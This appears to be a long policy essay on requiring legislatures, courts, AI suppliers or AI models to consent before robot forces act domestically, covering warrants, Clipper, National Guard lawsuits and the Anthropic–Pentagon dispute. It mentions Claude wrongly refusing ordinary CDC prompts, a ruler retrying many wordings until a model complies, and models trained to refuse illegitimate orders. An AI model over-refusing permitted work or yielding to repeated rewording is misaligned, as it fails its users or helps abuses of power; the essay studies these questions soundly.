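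*Chadha* is a bigger obstacle to giving a key to one legislator, such as the speaker in the 3-of-3 lock. American courts would probably object to one member of Congress controlling the executive in this way. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court also barred Congress from giving executive tasks to an official whom Congress can remove. An American lock would have to recognize an act of Congress rather than the speaker's personal consent.

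The president could still object as commander in chief. Presidents have claimed that the Constitution lets them use troops to protect federal property and officials, whatever the statutes say. A president might also argue that Congress can fund an army but can't direct its operations. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to provide for calling out the militia against insurrections. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress seems to have a stronger constitutional case here than it would for restricting the first use of nuclear weapons.

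Congress would have an even stronger legal case if it attached the condition when buying the robots, because nothing obliges it to pay for armed robots without locks. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass a defense bill every year, and that provisions are easier to add to that bill than to pass as separate laws. A president who considered the condition unconstitutional could tell soldiers to ignore it, but locked robots would still require the signatures.

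### Turning a vote into a signature

American law already uses signatures to certify a legislature's votes. After both chambers of Congress pass a bill, their presiding officers sign the final copy, and since 1892 the courts have accepted those signatures as proof that the bill passed. In 2006, however, President George W. Bush signed a budget law even though the two chambers had voted on different texts. A clerk had changed 13 months to 36 in the version sent to the House. Because the presiding officers had signed the bill, the courts refused to examine whether both chambers had passed the same text.

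Members who vote on an order for robots should therefore sign its hash, as the three key-holders did for the power station. If two chambers passed different texts, their signatures would then be on different hashes, and the lock would not accept one chamber's signatures as approval of the other's text.

The legislature then has to decide who operates the key. If the speaker signs after the vote, a robot can check the speaker's signature but not whether anybody voted. A dishonest or threatened speaker could sign without a vote, and a speaker who dislikes the result could refuse to sign.

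Giving every member a signing key and having the lock count the signatures would be safer. In a chamber of 300, the lock would require 151 signatures. Under one of the new post-quantum signature standards, each signature is about 2.4 kilobytes, so all 151 would total about 365 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The legislature's own staff would have to buy and maintain the signing devices. The legislature should also publish the signatures so that members can check whether anyone has used their keys without their knowledge.

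### If members are in jail or the chamber is dissolved

Suppose the president's party has 130 of the 300 seats, and the police detain 50 of the 170 opposition members. If a majority of those present is enough, the president's party wins by 130 votes to 120. If the lock always requires 151 signatures, the president is still 21 short. The threshold should therefore be a fixed share of all seats.

If stopping the robots also takes 151 signatures, the police can prevent it by detaining only 20 of the 170 opposition members. With a lower threshold of 100, they would have to detain 71. A minority could then obstruct legitimate missions, but 151 members could vote to restart them.

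With remote signing, members of South Korea's legislature would not have had to climb over the walls. But the police could also force a detained member's finger onto the device. A legislature could accept remote signatures for stopping a mission but require members to approve a mission in person and in public. If someone forced members to sign a halt, the robots would only return to their depot, though people could die if this happened during a real uprising.

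If a legislature is dissolved before an election, the question is who holds its key during the campaign. If the key passes to the president, the president gains by dissolving the chamber. If nobody holds it, the robots can't be used at home for weeks. Germany avoids this problem by keeping the old Bundestag in office until the new one meets. A lock could do the same by accepting the old members' keys until the new members have registered theirs.

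The Basic Law goes further for a foreign attack. While the country is in a formal state of defense, nobody can dissolve the Bundestag. If it can't meet, a Joint Committee can replace both it and the Bundesrat. The committee now has 48 members, two-thirds from the Bundestag and one-third from the Bundesrat, and the Bundestag's members may not be government ministers. The committee itself has to decide that the Bundestag can't meet, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of its members.

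A small committee can meet quickly, but a ruler could more easily arrest or frighten its members. If the committee could approve robot missions whenever parliament was unable to meet, a ruler might keep parliament from meeting so that only the committee's approval was needed. Allowing the committee only to stop missions would remove that incentive.

### Disputed votes

In March 2002 Germany's Bundesrat voted on an immigration law. Each state has to cast all its votes the same way, but one of Brandenburg's ministers called out yes and another no. The presiding officer counted the state as a yes, which gave the law its majority. In December the Constitutional Court declared the law void.

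Robots could have cleared people from many squares in those nine months. A lock should therefore treat a disputed approval as no approval and leave a presiding officer as little as possible to interpret. If each state had one registered key, Brandenburg would have had to either sign or not sign.

Legislators sometimes dispute who their presiding officer is. In January 2020 Venezuelan security forces kept Juan Guaidó, the opposition speaker, out of the National Assembly while a rival took his chair. Guaidó's supporters met at a newspaper's offices and re-elected him with 100 votes in a chamber of 167. If the legislature's key had belonged to whoever sat in the speaker's chair, the lock would have accepted the rival. If the lock had instead required signatures from a majority of members, which was 84, it could have accepted those of Guaidó's supporters wherever they met.

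It would still have needed a correct list of members, since some of the people who voted for Guaidó were substitutes for absent colleagues. Whoever keeps the list of valid keys can add false members or delete real ones, so changes to the list should require signatures from several parties and from the body that certifies elections. That body would also need protection. On the night of Yoon's decree, troops also went to South Korea's National Election Commission, took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems.

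## Could a court hold one of the keys?

Unlike a legislature, a judge can approve a request alone and at any hour. Police already rely on this, because they usually need a *warrant*, a judge's permission for one particular act, before they search a house or tap a telephone. The warrant requirement is the most familiar rule that makes the executive get another branch's consent before using coercion. A warrant also has roughly the same scope as a robot's mission order would, covering one task in one place for a limited time.

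### What a judge sees before signing

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause. This means roughly a fair chance that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, which is much less than proof. A sworn statement must support the request, and the warrant must describe the place to search and the people or things to seize. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948 that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should judge the evidence, because the officer is competing to catch criminals.

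A judge deciding on a search warrant usually has only the officer's written account. Police don't tell the suspect about the application because he might destroy the evidence, so nobody argues the other side. *New Case Challenges Unreliable Warrants*, by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such warrants, gives the example of Breonna Taylor, whom police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot dead in her home in 2020. Their warrant application said a postal inspector had told them she was receiving packages from a drug dealer. The magistrate signed the warrant without questioning the inspector, who later denied saying this. A judge whose consent was needed to use robots against a crowd would have the same problem if the only account of what the crowd was doing came from the army.

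Judges can also review warrants very quickly. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, used digital timestamps to measure how long Utah judges spent on more than 33,000 warrants. The median was three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten within 60 seconds. They approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions.

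Three minutes may be plenty for a simple request. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) noted that Utah's warrants range from drawing a suspected drunk driver's blood to forcing entry into a home. But longer statements should take longer to read, and UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports only an extremely weak link between length and reading time. So a judge could probably answer a request to use robots fast enough for most emergencies, but may not do much checking before answering.

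### Clipper: two keys in one branch

A warrant is a legal document, so a police officer with a battering ram can physically enter a house without one. In the 1990s the US government tried to make a machine enforce a requirement that two agencies cooperate.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The government would split the key into two parts, neither of which revealed anything by itself, and give one part to NIST, the standards institute, and the other to an office in the Treasury. Investigators would need both parts to listen to a call.

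This was a mathematically sound 2-of-2 threshold, but both key-holders were executive agencies. A court normally had to authorize the wiretap, yet the technology did not check whether it had. Under the Justice Department's 1994 procedures, the two agencies released their parts of the key once investigators certified that they had legal authority. An investigator willing to lie about a court order could therefore have obtained the key without one.

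The rebuilt key could also decrypt every call made with that chip, before or after the dates in the court's order. The government planned to limit this with decryption equipment that would delete the key when the order expired, so the limit depended on investigators using that equipment.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users shut investigators out. Each chip sent a block of data that identified its key to investigators, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from sending a fake block. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make calls that investigators could not decrypt. The government had kept the chip's encryption method secret, but an outsider with a test device still found the weakness, which is a good reason to let outsiders try to break a lock on automated forces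 before anyone depends on it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip.

### A protocol that needs the court

In 2014 the White House planned to leave Americans' call records with the phone companies and make the National Security Agency get a warrant to see them. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh, computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford, designed protocols to enforce this kind of rule with cryptography. The three main parties in these protocols are a data source, an investigator and a court, according to *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

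A simplified protocol of this kind could use *identity-based encryption*, a method that lets anyone lock a file under a label, such as a phone number and a date, using a single public key. Only the holder of the matching secret key can produce the key that opens files with that label. If the court holds the secret key, the steps are:

1. The phone company locks each customer's records for each day under a separate label.
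2. The investigator receives the locked records of many customers, so the company doesn't learn which one is under suspicion.
3. The investigator asks the court for one number's records from March 1 to March 7.
4. A judge who agrees uses the court's secret key to produce seven keys, one for each day.
5. The investigator opens those seven files. The records for March 8 stay locked, and so do everyone else's.

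If the encryption is sound, the investigator can't read the locked files without the court's help, and approval to open one week's files doesn't open the next week's. This improves on Clipper, where one rebuilt key opened everything.

The cryptography can't show that the judge read the request or that the investigator told the truth. It also can't stop the phone company from handing over its own unencrypted copies. Someone could also steal the court's secret key, though splitting it among several judges would make that harder.

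It would be harder to make a robot depend on a court in this way, because a robot's motors will turn for anyone who bypasses the lock, while an encrypted file is useless without the key, even to the owner of the computer it is on. A designer could encrypt the robot's crowd-control software and have the court release the key for each mission. But the software has to be decrypted while it runs, so the army could try to copy it during the first lawful mission and use it later without the court.

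### Keeping a public record of secret orders

Courts often keep surveillance orders secret and forbid technology companies from telling the people being watched. A court might also keep some robot missions secret, such as a raid on an armed group. When orders are secret, the public cannot know how often judges approve them or whether officials stay within them.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system for this problem. A judge adds a long random number to the text of an order and publishes a hash of the two together, called a *commitment*. Without the random number, someone could guess likely orders and compare their hashes with the published one. When the order no longer needs to be secret, the judge publishes the text and the number, and anyone can check that the text hasn't changed.

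Investigators and companies also publish commitments to their own actions. They can then give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. For example, a company could prove, without naming the customer, that it handed over only what the order covered.

The courts can also publish totals without revealing each court's figure. Suppose three courts approved 4, 9 and 2 secret orders, and all sums are taken modulo 100. The first court splits its 4 into 70, 11 and 23, the second splits its 9 into 35, 50 and 24, and the third splits its 2 into 8, 61 and 33. Each court sends one part to each of three servers. Each server adds the parts it receives, and the three publish 13, 22 and 80. These add up to 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the correct total. No server's data reveals how many orders any one court approved.

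Frankle and colleagues tested the methods and found that they run efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped courts would adopt the system once the proof of concept became reality.

A lock on automated forces could reject any order unless the court had published a cryptographic commitment to it. People would then know that a judge had approved a mission that night, even if they didn't know where. This would make it much harder to hide a series of approvals by one friendly judge, though it would not improve the judge's decisions.

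### Does the surveillance court ever refuse?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has reviewed the American government's requests to spy on suspected foreign agents since 1978. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal courts. They work in secret and usually hear only the government's side. A judge who held a key to robots might have to do the same in an emergency. Critics call the surveillance court a rubber stamp.

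How often the court changed or denied applications in 2025 depends heavily on whether one counts final or proposed applications. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them, eight with changes. The courts' administrators counted 257 proposed applications, including those for physical searches. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely.

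The two counts differ because the government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises doubts, the government can rewrite or withdraw the application, and the first count includes only any final version. A 100% approval rate for final applications is therefore very weak evidence of how strict the judges are. In the second count, 39% of proposals did not go through as first written.

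In 2013 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months, so the simple claim that it is a rubber stamp is wrong. Lawfare pointed out that the figure excluded corrections of typing errors, but also that it was an attempt to measure mostly informal conversations. The court still refused only about 1% of proposals completely, and the figures don't show whether the changes mattered. According to CIO, the law professor Stephen Vladeck called the data "practically useless" without information about what the court had objected to.

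The court's defenders also say that officials expect weak applications to be refused and so never file them. Statistics can't confirm this, because there is no record of applications that nobody wrote. The claim is plausible, and for a robot lock such deterrence would be a success, because the robots would stay in the depot. But it would deter officials only when a judge could see the weakness in the paperwork.

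The judges can miss serious problems in an application, as they did in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. They depended on the FBI for the facts and approved surveillance of Page four times. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications and concluded that an FBI lawyer had altered an email. The case may have been unusual, since the department later reviewed 29 other applications and reported only two material errors. But a ruler who wanted to clear protesters from a square would have a stronger motive to lie than the FBI usually has.

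The court would benefit from hearing someone whose job is to argue against the request. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to give it another view. A consent rule for automated forces could require such an advocate for every order and give the advocate independent access to local officials and cameras.

The surveillance law also bars the government from taking a denied application to another judge of the same court. A lock needs the same rule. If each of ten judges had an independent 10% chance of approving a wrongful order, a president who could ask them one after another would get an approval 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A random draw should pick the judge, and only a higher court should be able to reverse a refusal.

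### Rulings that come after the troops

Courts review the domestic use of force more often after it has begun than before. Since June 2025, President Trump has sent the National Guard, a part-time military force that governors normally command in their own states, into several cities whose leaders did not want it. The resulting lawsuits show how long such review can take.

For Los Angeles and Chicago, Trump relied on a law that lets a president call state Guard units into federal service in three situations. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, quotes them: an invasion or the danger of one, a rebellion or the danger of one, or a president who is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Trump claimed other powers in Washington, which is not a state.

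| City | Troops called up | First ruling against the president | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | June 7, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | An appeals court let the troops stay, then ruled against the president on October 23, 2026 |
| Washington | August 2025 | November 2025 | An appeals court paused the ruling in December 2025, and troops were still there in October 2026 |
| Chicago | October 4, 2025 | October 9, 2025 | The deployment stayed blocked, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it on December 23, 2025 |

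The president called up 4,000 California Guard troops for Los Angeles, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* (2026). A district judge ruled against him within five days. On June 19, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that courts could review the call-up but that it was probably lawful (JURIST, *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California*, 2025). Another panel found the call-up probably illegal 503 days after it began, when the troops had been gone for months.

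The first panel had asked only whether the president's view of the facts and law fell within a "range of honest judgment". In a later statement in *Newsom v. Trump*, a judge of the same court complained that the panel had worked on an aggressively short timetable and mostly deferred to the president on whether he was acting legally. A judge who had to approve a robot mission within an hour would feel the same pressure to defer.

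The courts have taken longest in Washington, where troops patrolled the streets and supported arrests, and their number peaked at about 5,000. The appeals court heard arguments on October 14, 2026, more than 14 months after the deployment began. By then the government had extended the mission until January 2029, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026).

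The president called up 300 Illinois Guard members for Chicago on October 4, and Texas Guard members followed a day later. A judge blocked the deployment on October 9. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court refused by 6 votes to 3 to lift the block while the case continued. The justices decided only what was likely at a preliminary stage and did not settle whether courts may review a president's findings under the law. The president then announced that he was ending the Chicago call-up, according to the *Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal* (2026), which his opponents filed in January.

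What happened during the appeal mattered more than how quickly the first judge ruled. Judges in Los Angeles and Chicago both ruled within five days of the call-up. The troops stayed in Los Angeles because a higher court suspended the ruling, but in Chicago the block remained in force during the appeal. If the lock required a judge's signature, every president would be blocked from the start, and the machines couldn't move while the case was in court. Without that requirement, a ruling that took even five days would come far too late to restrain robots.

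These cases are imperfect precedents for a coup. The troops were human, and their stated purposes were protecting federal staff and property or fighting crime. The government also argued its case in court and, in Chicago, accepted the result, whereas a leader trying to keep power illegally might ignore a ruling.

### The mob outside the courthouse

Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority in the Chicago case but worried about its reasoning. He imagined a mob outside the federal courthouse in Philadelphia threatening to attack the judges. The army can't get there in time, the police are outnumbered, and the president wants to call up the Guard. Kavanaugh thought that under the majority's reading, the president presumably couldn't use the law to call up the Guard.

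Giving a court a key would complicate this case, because the judge who has to approve the rescue might be inside the building. The system would need judges on duty in other cities. An emergency exception would be simpler, but it would bring back the problem of a leader who declares emergencies.

Kavanaugh also noted that the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular army more and the Guard less. Just Security reported that legal scholars saw two options still open, the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent constitutional power, though the majority's reasoning makes both harder to use. If a court held a key to the army's robots, a president would have a similar incentive to use other forces, and would send the border police's robots if those didn't need a court's consent.

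American judges might not want to hold a key, because federal courts decide disputes between parties and generally don't give advice in advance. Warrants are an old exception, but they concern evidence of a crime, not whether to send an armed force into a city. Congress could reduce the difficulty by asking the judge only whether the law's conditions are met and leaving the president to decide whether to use the force.

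### Which legal tests can a machine check?

A robot can check whether a signature is valid, whether the robot is inside the permitted area and whether the order has expired, because each check compares one number with another. Most of the questions that courts argued over in 2025 and 2026 can't be expressed as comparisons between numbers.

The district judge in Chicago read the word "unable" to mean literally incapable. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in the Supreme Court, thought this implausible. He compared the president to a lawyer who tells a judge that he is "unable" to start a trial because he has to be in another court that day. The lawyer could physically turn up, but the consequences would be unacceptable. A program could count the available officers, but someone would have to decide which consequences are unacceptable.

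Courts can reinterpret even words that look easy. On appeal in the Chicago case, neither side disputed that "regular forces" meant civilian federal officers. The Supreme Court asked both sides to reconsider, then concluded that the term probably meant the regular military. A robot programmed with the earlier reading in early October would have needed reprogramming by Christmas.

A test for whether a rebellion exists is just as hard to program, because a president and the courts can look at the same protests and disagree. GBH (2025) reported that two lower courts rejected the president's claim that Chicago faced a rebellion or the danger of one. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit found the same claim about Los Angeles outside even the generous range of honest judgment, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a press release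 from California's governor, who had brought the case.

A workable lock would leave these judgments to the judge, who would turn the answers into limits that a robot can measure:

| Legal question | What the robot can check | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Has a court consented? | The assigned judge's signature is valid | Whether the request is truthful |
| Is there a rebellion? | The judge has signed a finding that there is | Whether the unrest amounts to one |
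| Is force necessary? | The permission is recent and has not expired | Whether the police could cope without robots |
| Is the force proportionate? | The number of robots is within the limit and weapons are locked | Whether the likely harm is justified |

Facts can change after the judge signs. Suppose a crowd is throwing petrol bombs at 6 p.m. and the judge permits robots to use force until midnight. By 9 the crowd may be singing and force no longer necessary, but the permission is still valid. Human soldiers might notice the change and stop. An AI trained to follow the law might also notice, but the judge's signature would not make it stop. With shorter permissions, the judge would have to decide sooner whether force was still necessary.

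## Could the companies that supply the AI, or the AI itself, refuse?

A speaker's or a judge's consent is needed only if a law requires it, but a company that supplies an army's AI already has some influence because it negotiates the contract and trains the model. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the US military's use of its AI, Claude. The government responded by excluding Claude from the military's supply chain.

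### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

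According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform in fall 2025 and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

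Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

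The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

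### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own contract with the department. It named three red lines, which ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said it would protect these limits by providing its models only through the cloud, controlling its own safety software and keeping employees with security clearances involved.

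The contract nevertheless allowed all lawful purposes. Its weapons clause barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each use of force, so this clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI said the contract held the department to the standards in force at signing, which would at least prevent a later directive from loosening them. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

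In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He runs the competitor that had just lost the business. Outsiders can't check his claim because they can't inspect software on classified systems.

### Contracts, hosted models and weights

A supplier can influence an army's use of its model in three ways, and they differ in what happens when an officer gives a wrongful order.

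| Arrangement | What the supplier can do about the order |
|---|---|
| A contract prohibits the use | Sue or end the contract, if it finds out |
| The supplier runs the model on computers it controls | Block the request before the model answers |
| The army has the model's weights for good | Nothing, except refuse to supply the next version |

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behavior. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

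Anthropic had only a contract, not the veto power that people talked about. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found it undisputed that the company couldn't see the department's prompts or use technical means to enforce its usage terms. It also couldn't change or shut down a model that the department had deployed. If an officer had used Claude to plan an attack on the square, Anthropic might not have known until it was in the news.

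Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. That would have been closer to requiring the company's consent, but even on his account, nothing in the software would have stopped the department from going ahead without an answer.

The supplier's refusal can stop the army only if the supplier hosts the model, because the army then needs the supplier's computers to get an answer. The supplier also has to know what a request is for. Forethought points out that government contracts often require companies to retain no data, which makes it hard to notice that twenty harmless-looking requests are together part of a crackdown. If the safety software lets through everything it doesn't flag, the supplier has only a veto, with the same weaknesses as any off-switch. To require the supplier's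 consent, the computers would have to reject every domestic mission until the supplier approved it.

Anthropic's two exceptions would also have left a large gap. If Claude had planned an operation in which unarmed robots pushed people out of the square, the operation would have been neither lethal warfare nor, on most readings, mass surveillance.

### Two courts, two definitions

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for its criticism. But the ruling would not have secured Anthropic's two exceptions, because Lin also said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

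The second law, from 2018, refers to "any person". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under that law by 2 votes to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that "prevent the model from performing tasks that Anthropic wishes to prevent". These restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. After a dispute about a military operation abroad, the department was left "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

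Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The court accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

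This reasoning applies to much more than contract terms. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. A company that openly trained its AI not to attack citizens would seem to fit those definitions too. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered subversive acts by deceptive means, but not honest enforcement of known restrictions.

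The ruling allows the department to exclude such a company but doesn't require it to. Congress could probably protect suppliers by legally requiring the refusal in military AI, since the department could hardly treat obeying the law as sabotage.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20 Morse (2026) still expected the court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases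 since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision on the request is known, so the designation stands.

### Should a company have a veto?

Voters can't remove Anthropic's directors as they can a president who misuses the army. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". A commander also needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Even Lawfare, which found serious legal faults in the designation, granted that some concerns about a supplier's reliability were real in Claude's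 case.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic was guarding against: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported.

Anthropic's best argument is that it was declining to sell something, which companies do every day. At the appeals hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Also, a promise to stay within the law protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the Insurrection Act already lets a president send troops into a city on broad grounds.

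I think the democratic objection is right about a company that writes its own rules and could stop a war alone. It might use that power to bargain for favors or to advance a plot of its own. The objection is much weaker if a legislature has defined the refusal and given the company one key among several. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the company could neither start a mission nor block one by itself. The objection also assumes that voters can still remove the president, which is in doubt once he has postponed an election and ordered the army to clear the square.

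A supplier is still a weak key-holder by the usual tests, because the government is a large customer, can threaten the rest of its business, and can replace it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. One of them is Elon Musk's xAI. According to Just Security, a Pentagon official declared that a government version of xAI's model Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war.

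If any one supplier's consent is enough, competition weakens the check. If four companies each had a 40% chance of accepting a wrongful use, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.6^4, or about 87%.

### Training the AI to refuse

If a company trains a model to refuse, every copy of the weights will include that training. The refusal could still work after the company has lost its contract and its access, unless the army removed it with further training.

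In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. They call an agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". They would give AI agents legal duties but not rights, and they think the requirement to obey the law matters most when governments use the agents.

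Forethought lists unsettled questions, including which laws an AI should follow, how it should judge whether an action would break them, and in which settings the law should require it to follow them. These questions are hard to answer in a crisis. In the National Guard cases, for example, judges disagreed about the word "unable". A president's lawyers could also give the AI a memo declaring the operation legal. If a decree or an old statute did allow the operation, an AI that followed only the law would help clear the square.

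In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI to behave, Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is to look beyond whether it is legal and consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the leader to account, and whether the leader is acting openly.

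This would cover the president who has a legal memo, but it would give more discretion to the AI and the company that trained it, which strengthens the democratic objection. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models. Since March 2025 the Defense Department had been using Claude Gov, a specialized version for national security customers, so the passage on power grabs may not have applied to the model the military used.

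Unlike a soldier in the square, who can see the crowd, a command AI has only the information that its operators and sensors give it. Its operators can also divide the work. They might ask for a map of the exits in one session, a battery schedule in another and a list of faces in a third, without mentioning protesters in any of them.

Training can also make an AI refuse when it shouldn't. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In an emergency, a similar mistake could keep robots from reaching people who needed help.

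Recent research gives mixed evidence on whether trained values carry over to situations the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero, although the training looked quite different from the test. Training on cases resembling the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model reasons works better than drilling it on examples. But in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

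Developers can test whether a model would refuse to help with a coup only in simulations. A model that refuses in a simulation might still comply when a real order comes through military channels in routine official language.

### A thousand copies are one key-holder

If an army replaces 1,000 officers with 1,000 copies of one model, a ruler no longer needs 1,000 independent consents, because every copy has the same weights. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that the choices of such copies are highly correlated, so the copies tend to repeat the same mistake.

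In theory, requiring approval from 70 of 100 independent officers would stop almost every wrongful order. But if 100 copies of an AI model all judge the order the same way, their approvals amount to one decision. If the model has a 40% chance of approving the order, there is a 40% chance that all 100 copies approve it.

Copies of a model don't always give identical answers, because they may see different information and developers usually build some randomness into their replies. That variation can help the ruler. If a model agrees to a wrongful request only 5% of the time, a ruler who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one yes (1 − 0.95^50). He can search in private for a wording that works, then give it to every copy.

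Each request to a human officer would be risky for a ruler, because the first colonel to refuse would remember it and might warn others. An AI copy that refuses may keep no memory of the request after the session ends, and people outside the room might never find out. Forethought suggests that government AI systems could automatically report suspicious behavior to a body such as a surveillance court or a congressional committee. If those reports included refused requests, a ruler couldn't test 50 wordings without alerting the people he hoped to surprise.

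### Requiring several models to agree

Tom Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down, which would give the second company a veto. A stricter safeguard would require approval from several models built by different companies and running on separately controlled computers.

Suppose each of three models would approve a wrongful order with probability 0.1 and a rightful one with probability 0.95. The third column is based on a 5% chance that something makes all three approve a wrongful order together. As before, the inputs are only illustrative.

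| Rule | Wrongful order passes, models independent | Wrongful order passes, with a shared failure | Rightful order passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10.0% | 14.5% | 95.0% |
| 2-of-3 models | 2.8% | 7.7% | 99.3% |
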